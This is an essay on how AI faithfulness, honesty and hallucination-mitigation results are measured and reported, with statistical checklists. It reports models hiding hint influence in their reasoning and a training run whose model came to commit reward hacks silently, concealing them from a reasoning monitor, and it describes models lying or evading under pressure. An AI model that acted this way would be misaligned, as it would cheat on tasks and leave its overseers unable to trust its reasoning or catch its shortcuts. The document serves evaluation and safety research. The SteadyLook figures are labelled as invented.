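
The hint test plants a known influence and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 open-weight models. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of five hints that pointed to a wrong option. One hint attributed the answer to a professor, for example, and another placed it in the question's metadata. If the model switched to the hinted option, the case counted as influenced. The faithfulness rate is

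influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced cases

The denominator of the faithfulness rate leaves out every case where the hint didn't influence the model. Young found 10,276 influenced cases, about a third of all hinted questions, and they were unevenly spread over the models. A method that makes a model resist hints shrinks this denominator. Suppose a model acknowledges 70 of 100 influences, and training then eliminates 50 of the acknowledged influences. The faithfulness rate falls from 70% to 40%, although the number of unacknowledged influences is still 30.

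Some switches to the hinted option would have happened without the hint, so the reasoning shouldn't be expected to mention it in those cases. Switches to other options give a rough estimate of how many there were. Suppose that, on four-option questions, 300 answers move to the hinted option and a total of 100 move to the two remaining options. If chance switches are spread evenly across the alternatives, about 50 of the 300 were due to chance. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 150 cases, the raw rate is 150/300, or 50%, and the corrected rate is 150/250, or 60%. Chance switches may not be spread evenly, since a hint might point to an unusually tempting wrong answer. Young's rates don't include this correction, but he ran the models at temperature 0, which should keep random switches rare.

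### Three graders, one set of reasoning

Young applied three automatic graders to the same 10,276 cases. A list of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. A pipeline that passed the remaining cases to three language models found one in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%. (The figure for the text patterns is doubtful, because the paper's own breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%. The other two are consistent with their breakdowns.)

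The last column of this table applies Claude Sonnet 4's rate to each model's influenced cases.

| | Influenced cases | Pipeline, rate and rank | Claude Sonnet 4, rate and rank | Unacknowledged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) | 415 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) | 301 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) | 189 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) | 369 |

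Seed-1.6-Flash has the lowest faithfulness rate under both graders. Yet Qwen3.5-27B has more unacknowledged cases, because hints changed its answers more than twice as often. Someone who wants fewer answers changed by a hint without acknowledgment would therefore prefer Seed-1.6-Flash.

The graders disagreed most about sycophancy hints, which rely on the model's deference to someone's opinion. The pipeline found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the pipeline found one, and in 2 cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. In a typical disagreement, the model mentions a professor's answer, says it will analyze the question carefully, and then "also" arrives at the same answer. The pipeline counts the mention as an acknowledgment, but Claude Sonnet 4 treats the hint as incidental because the model presents its analysis as independent.

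Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter reading seems better for judging whether the reasoning is a true account, because the model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached the new one independently is suspect. For someone monitoring the model, a bare mention of the hint may be enough to prompt a closer look.

Scores also depend on which part of the output is graded. In Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), keyword matching found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of the answer text, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

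### A faithfulness score that tracked accuracy

An easier test is to ask a model each question twice, with and without written reasoning. If the answer is the same, the model may have reached it before writing the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) used the share of unchanged answers to measure unfaithfulness. In one family of models, unfaithfulness was lowest at 13 billion parameters and rose again in larger models.

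In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the test with three other model families on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They noticed that weak models often favour one letter whatever the question. Such a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it looks unfaithful when it is only biased. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, measured how often the model still chose the same letter, and divided the original score by that share.

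Two imaginary models answering four-option questions illustrate the effect of the division. The first always picks "A". The second knows most of the answers and still picks them when they are moved to another letter. Higher scores mean less faithful reasoning.

| | Always picks "A" | Knows most answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer with and without reasoning | 100% | 80% |
| Same letter after shuffling | 100% | 25% |
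| Normalised score | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The first model is less faithful by the original score, but the second is less faithful by the normalised score. In Bentham and colleagues' data, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original score (R² = 0.025) and 74% of the variation in the normalised one. They conclude that the measure is too reductive to capture faithfulness.

That conclusion is sound, but the normalisation probably creates part of the correlation. A model that can answer the questions correctly will choose different letters when the answers are relettered, so the divisor shrinks as accuracy rises. The original test also has a more basic weakness, because a model that can already work out that 7 × 8 is 56 will give the same answer with or without written working, and that doesn't make the working false.

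Accuracy also confounds newer tests of faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic detectors with human labels of unfaithful reasoning. Flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful had an AUROC of 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built metric, because 69% of the unfaithful reasoning came with wrong answers. Only an LLM judge did better, at 0.782. Among wrong answers alone, none of the metrics was detectably better than chance, while the judge reached 0.679. A metric can therefore appear to detect unfaithful reasoning when it mostly detects mistakes, and a mitigation method that only made a model more accurate might appear to make its reasoning more faithful.

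### Fewer admitted shortcuts

Counting what a model admits in its reasoning creates a further problem:

admitted faults = faults × share of faults admitted

The count of faults falls if the model commits fewer of them, but also if it stops mentioning them. Google described a case of this in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a training run had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways to get a high training score without doing the task as intended.

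During training, hacking-related terminology became 61% less frequent. A monitor that counted those words would have recorded a large improvement. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of reward hacks the model committed silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The three figures measure different things. The 61% refers to how often certain words appeared, and the last two percentages are shares of reward hacks, not of all tasks. If the 26% were an increase in the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would become 126. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would fall from 89 to 80. That is a drop of only 10%, so the 61% can't also be the fall in openly discussed hacks.

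Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused them to disappear in the first. Google observed the effect in one small run that did not feed into any production model, so its size may differ in other runs. Google found the hidden shortcuts only because it also examined the solutions. A developer who examined only the reasoning could not have distinguished the first run from a successful mitigation.

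### Belief has no answer key

Honesty scores share several problems with hallucination metrics. Evasion on MASK works like abstention on factual questions, the hint test score depends on its denominator, and a lenient grader can change the models' ranking. Hallucination labels, though, can often be checked against a firmer reference. When Neuhaus and Hein doubted POPE's labels, they had people look at the photographs again, but a model's belief can't be checked that directly.

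MASK infers a model's belief from consistent answers to neutral questions. This is reasonable, but other questions might lead to a different inferred belief. The hand-labelled examples test whether the judge interpreted the responses correctly, not whether those responses show what the model believes.

Intent is even harder to establish. Ren and colleagues built it into the scenarios and did not check it in each response. A model that drafts a misleading press statement on request might be trying to deceive the public or just playing a role. As a partial check, they asked GPT-4o a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure. Its answers about whether it had lied matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had classed as honest or dishonest. This is some evidence that the labels capture lying, but it relies on self-reports from the model whose honesty is in question.

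The hint test is more reliable in one respect, because the researcher plants the hint and can see the answer change. But the change doesn't show how much the hint contributed. The model might have already rated two options almost equally, so that even a weak influence from the hint was enough to decide between them. In that case, reasoning that mostly discusses the chemistry could be a fair account of how it chose.

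## What a report on a mitigation method should contain

Evaluation software has to count right and wrong answers before it can calculate a score, so the counts needed to tell whether a mitigation method removed false claims or only replaced them with omissions usually exist already. Publishing them takes little effort, and a few control runs can rule out many of the other explanations for a gain.

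### What papers report now

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers papers that introduce benchmarks, but reporting on mitigation methods has gaps too. According to *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, most mitigation studies mainly report hallucination rates and do little to evaluate informativeness or broader abilities.

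Some recent papers report more. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (Sarker, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model so that its internal representation of an image changes little when parts of the image are masked. On AMBER, the method lowered CHAIR for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 7.8% to 4.2% and raised Cover from 51.0% to 61.1%, so the model saying less can't explain the drop in CHAIR. The paper also reports slight improvements on two general tests of visual question answering, and it separates baselines the researchers ran themselves from figures they copied from other papers. The abstract leads with the drop in CHAIR, which was 46% to 63% across three models. Only the conclusion reports that the share of descriptions with any hallucination fell by 23% to 51%.

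Their POPE result is weaker. On the adversarial version, the method's accuracy was 83.56%, compared with 82.57% for VTI, a rival that adjusts the model's internal values as it runs. Recall, calculated from their precision and F1 figures, was 81.5% against 80.0%, and the false-yes rate was 14.4% against 14.9%. The method made slightly fewer errors of both kinds, so a shift towards "yes" doesn't explain the gap. But the gap is only about 30 questions in 3,000, which chance alone could easily produce. The VTI figures also come from an earlier publication, and the main text gives no error bars.

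### A checklist

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) criticises a "highest number is best" mentality, in which developers bold the top score without testing whether its lead could be due to chance. The checklist below adds Miller's remedy to the remedies for particular metrics.

| What to report | Error it catches | Who proposed or used it |
|---|---|---|
| True and false positives and negatives for each subset | A gain on easy questions that hides a loss on hard ones | Neuhaus and Hein |
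| Yes ratio and false-yes rate | A shift towards "yes" that looks like less hallucination | Li and colleagues for the yes ratio; Lee |
| Answers fixed and answers broken | Damage to answers that were already correct | Yin and colleagues |
| Greedy decoding, a constant shift and matched noise as controls | Gains from decoding or from a moved threshold | Bendre and colleagues |
| Coverage and general capability | Saying less, or losing other abilities | *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* |
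| Hallucination rate at equal recall | Gains that early stopping would also produce | Lee |
| Abstention rate, with the penalty for errors stated in advance | Fewer errors through more refusals | Kalai and colleagues |
| How the software or judge read the answers, and how often it erred | Misread answers and lenient grading | Bean and colleagues; Godbole and Jia |
| Number of questions, confidence intervals and a paired test | Differences due to chance | Miller |
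| The denominator of every rate | Comparisons between shares of different totals | Follows from the definitions |

The counts of fixed and broken answers are most useful when the paper gives them separately for present and absent objects. The constant shift takes the least compute of the controls, because the researcher can apply it to scores the model has already produced.

### Standard errors and paired tests

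The standard error is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For accuracy p on n independent questions, it is

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

At 87% accuracy on 3,000 questions, the standard error is 0.61 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 85.8% to 88.2%. If two systems each have this standard error, their difference has a standard error of √(0.61² + 0.61²), or 0.87 points. The measured accuracies of two equally good systems would then differ by a point or more about a quarter of the time.

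That calculation treats the two systems as if they had answered different questions. When they answer the same ones, a hard question usually hurts both, and a paired test takes advantage of this. McNemar's test, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, uses only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. For a mitigation method, these are the b answers it fixes and the c answers it breaks:

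χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the method made no real difference. All three methods in this example gain exactly one point on 3,000 questions:

| Fixed | Broken | χ² | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 16.8 | Yes |
| 100 | 70 | 4.9 | Yes |
| 165 | 135 | 2.8 | No |

A one-point gain is significant here only if the method changes the correctness of at most 218 answers. Readers can't tell whether it meets that condition unless the report states how many answers the method fixed and how many it broke.

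A paired test can detect a gain that looks like noise in an unpaired comparison. Shin's contrast with no image fixed 38 answers and broke 16 on 2,400 questions, a gain of 0.9 points. This is smaller than the unpaired standard error of 1.1 points, but McNemar's test gives a χ² of 8.2. Running the test separately on questions about present and absent objects would also show whether recall or the false-yes rate changed.

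When few answers change, an exact version of the test is safer. It calculates the probability of b or more heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) uses this test to evaluate a way for models to exchange information without text. With one setting, a gain of 2.6 points on 5,632 questions was significant, but gains of 2.1 points on 1,150 questions and 1.8 points on 500 were not.

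Researchers can also calculate in advance the smallest gain a test could detect. In Miller's example, about 970 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. Detecting a one-point difference would take nine times as many, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. If a method changes the correctness of 10% of answers on a 3,000-question test, the true gain has to be about 1.6 points for an 80% chance of detection, and many mitigation papers report smaller gains.

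Testing many combinations makes false positives more likely. Three models and three versions of POPE give nine comparisons. If these were independent and the method had no effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 37%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, therefore combines pairing by question with a correction for the number of comparisons. Software can do much of this. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired comparisons that reads the output of two common evaluation packages directly.

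### Questions that share an image

The formula for the standard error assumes independent questions, but POPE asks six about each image. If a photograph is dark or crowded, the model may get several of them wrong. For groups of m questions whose scores correlate at r, Miller's correction multiplies the standard error by

√[1 + (m − 1)r]

With six questions and a correlation of 0.1, a standard error of 0.61 points grows to 0.75. The effect varies a lot between benchmarks. Miller measured a corrected standard error 3.05 times as large as the simple one on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

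Pooling POPE's three versions creates a worse problem, because the 9,000 pooled questions include each question about a present object three times. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.37 points on the pooled set, but counting each repeated question once raises it to about 0.57.

The bootstrap handles shared images, and it also works for metrics such as F1 and CHAIRi that aren't simple averages over questions:

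1. Draw 500 images at random from the 500 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take both systems' answers or captions for the drawn images and calculate the difference in the metric.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Lee and Bendre and colleagues both resample whole images in this way.

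Researchers should choose a threshold or correction strength on data separate from the test data. If they need all the images for testing, cross-fitting is a compromise. Lee chose the end-of-sequence bias on one half of the images and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves, and repeated this for five random splits. This way, every image is tested with a bias chosen on other images.

### What error bars leave out

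*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Under greedy decoding the answers barely vary, so a one-point gain in benchmark accuracy is almost certain to reappear if someone repeats the test. A claim that a method reduces hallucination in general is about the wider population, so it needs the interval for generalized accuracy, which is wider. A draft NIST guide to benchmark evaluations, open for comment until March 2026, recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade news site Executive Gov.

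*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that disagreement between LLM judges adds uncertainty that more test questions don't remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) argues the same about prompt wording and temperature. A large test can therefore produce a narrow interval around a number that would change with another judge or prompt. For methods that retrain a model, the interval also leaves out variation between training runs.

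### Which measure answers which question

The right measure depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Reader's question | Measure that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the model see better? | Recall at the same false-yes rate, or the whole ROC curve |
| Does it make fewer false claims about absent objects? | False-yes rate |
| Does it miss fewer objects? | Recall, or coverage for captions |
| Do its captions contain fewer inventions for the same amount of content? | Hallucination rate at equal recall |
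| How often will a "yes" be wrong in my application? | One minus precision, recalculated for the expected prevalence |
| Is it more useful if a false claim costs k times as much as an omission? | Cost-weighted score at that k |
| Is it better at knowing when not to answer? | Errors per attempt at the same abstention rate |
| Are its long answers more reliable? | Errors per claim and per response, with the number of correct claims |
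| Is it more honest under pressure? | Shares of honest answers, lies and evasions, listed separately |

A cost-weighted score adds up the harm from both kinds of error:

cost per 100 questions = 100 × (k × false positives + omissions) / all questions

A lower cost is better. If k is 1, the cost is the percentage of wrong answers, so accuracy is a cost-weighted score that treats both errors as equally bad. A method that reduces both kinds of error has a lower cost at every k. If it reduces one kind and increases the other, the paper should state the break-even value of k.

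The score also depends on the mix of questions. For a use in which a share π of the objects asked about are present, the cost is

100 × [π × (1 − recall) + k × (1 − π) × false-yes rate]

### A short report for an invented method

SteadyLook is an invented method, and its results here are fictional. The test is the adversarial version of POPE, with 1,500 questions about objects that are present in the image and 1,500 about objects that are absent. Every system uses greedy decoding, and none abstains. The control adds a constant, chosen on separate images, to the original model's margin so that the yes ratio matches SteadyLook's.

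| Invented results | Original model | SteadyLook | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives / omissions | 1,200 / 300 | 1,275 / 225 | 1,266 / 234 |
| True negatives / hallucinations | 1,350 / 150 | 1,305 / 195 | 1,296 / 204 |
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| F1 | 84.2% | 85.9% | 85.3% |
| Recall | 80.0% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| False-yes rate | 10.0% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Yes ratio | 45.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
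| Present objects: fixed / broken | – | 90 / 15 | 66 / 0 |
| Absent objects: fixed / broken | – | 20 / 65 | 0 / 54 |
| Cost per 100 questions, k = 0.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| k = 1 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| k = 2 | 20.0 | 20.5 | 21.4 |
| k = 5 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 41.8 |

SteadyLook's accuracy is 1.0 points higher than the original model's (95% interval 0.1 to 1.9, resampled by image) and 0.6 points higher than the constant shift's (−0.1 to 1.3). On absent objects alone, it made 65 correct answers wrong and 20 wrong answers correct, so the rise in hallucinations is far larger than chance would produce.

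For captions of 500 separate images, the method lowered CHAIRi from 14.0% to 9.0% and recall from 80% to 72%. When the original model was stopped early to reach the same recall, its CHAIRi was 10.2%, so the method's improvement at equal recall was 1.2 points (−0.4 to 2.8). Accuracy on 1,500 general multiple-choice questions changed by −0.6 points (−2.4 to 1.2).

A paper could report three improvements by leading with accuracy, F1 and CHAIRi. An accurate abstract would instead say that, on yes/no questions, SteadyLook misses fewer objects but makes more false claims, and that its captions are not clearly better than shorter ones from the original model.

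SteadyLook's errors are less harmful overall than the original model's only if a false claim is less than 1.67 times as harmful as an omission. This threshold assumes that half of the objects asked about are present. If only 10% were present and the error rates stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 0.19, so an omission would have to be more than five times as harmful as a false claim.

### Objections

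A table with thirteen rows has no natural order, but a leaderboard can sort models by cost at a stated k. Sorting this way requires no more assumptions than sorting by accuracy, which already sets k to 1. F1 also sets k, to a value that changes with the model's own score. The leaderboard can let visitors change k and see whether the order holds.

Researchers should fix the main value of k before they see the results, since otherwise they could choose the one that favours their method. For questions that allow abstention, Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm from errors, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They suggest standard confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% instead. For false claims and omissions, researchers can similarly report results at several values of k to cover different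 levels of relative harm.

Readers may skip long tables, so a paper can put the false-yes rate and recall in its abstract, or the hallucination rate and coverage for captions, and leave the rest to an appendix. Bean and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for their own checklist, with an explanation for every item that the researchers skipped. It would be even better to publish each system's answer to each question. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* does this for 19 models, so anyone can recompute its figures without running a model. Publishing answers would also let later researchers run paired tests against published baselines, which isn't possible with the VTI figures that Sarker and colleagues copied.

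The hardest objection is that some errors do more harm than others, even within a single use. An invented chair in a holiday photograph is harmless, while an invented tumour in a scan might lead to surgery, yet a single value of k counts them equally. Separate weights for minor and serious errors would help, but they require reliable severity labels, which yes/no tests like POPE don't have. Comparing hallucination rates at matched recall avoids part of the problem, because it doesn't require choosing how many omissions count as much as one hallucination. It still doesn't show whether the remaining false claims are the harmless ones.
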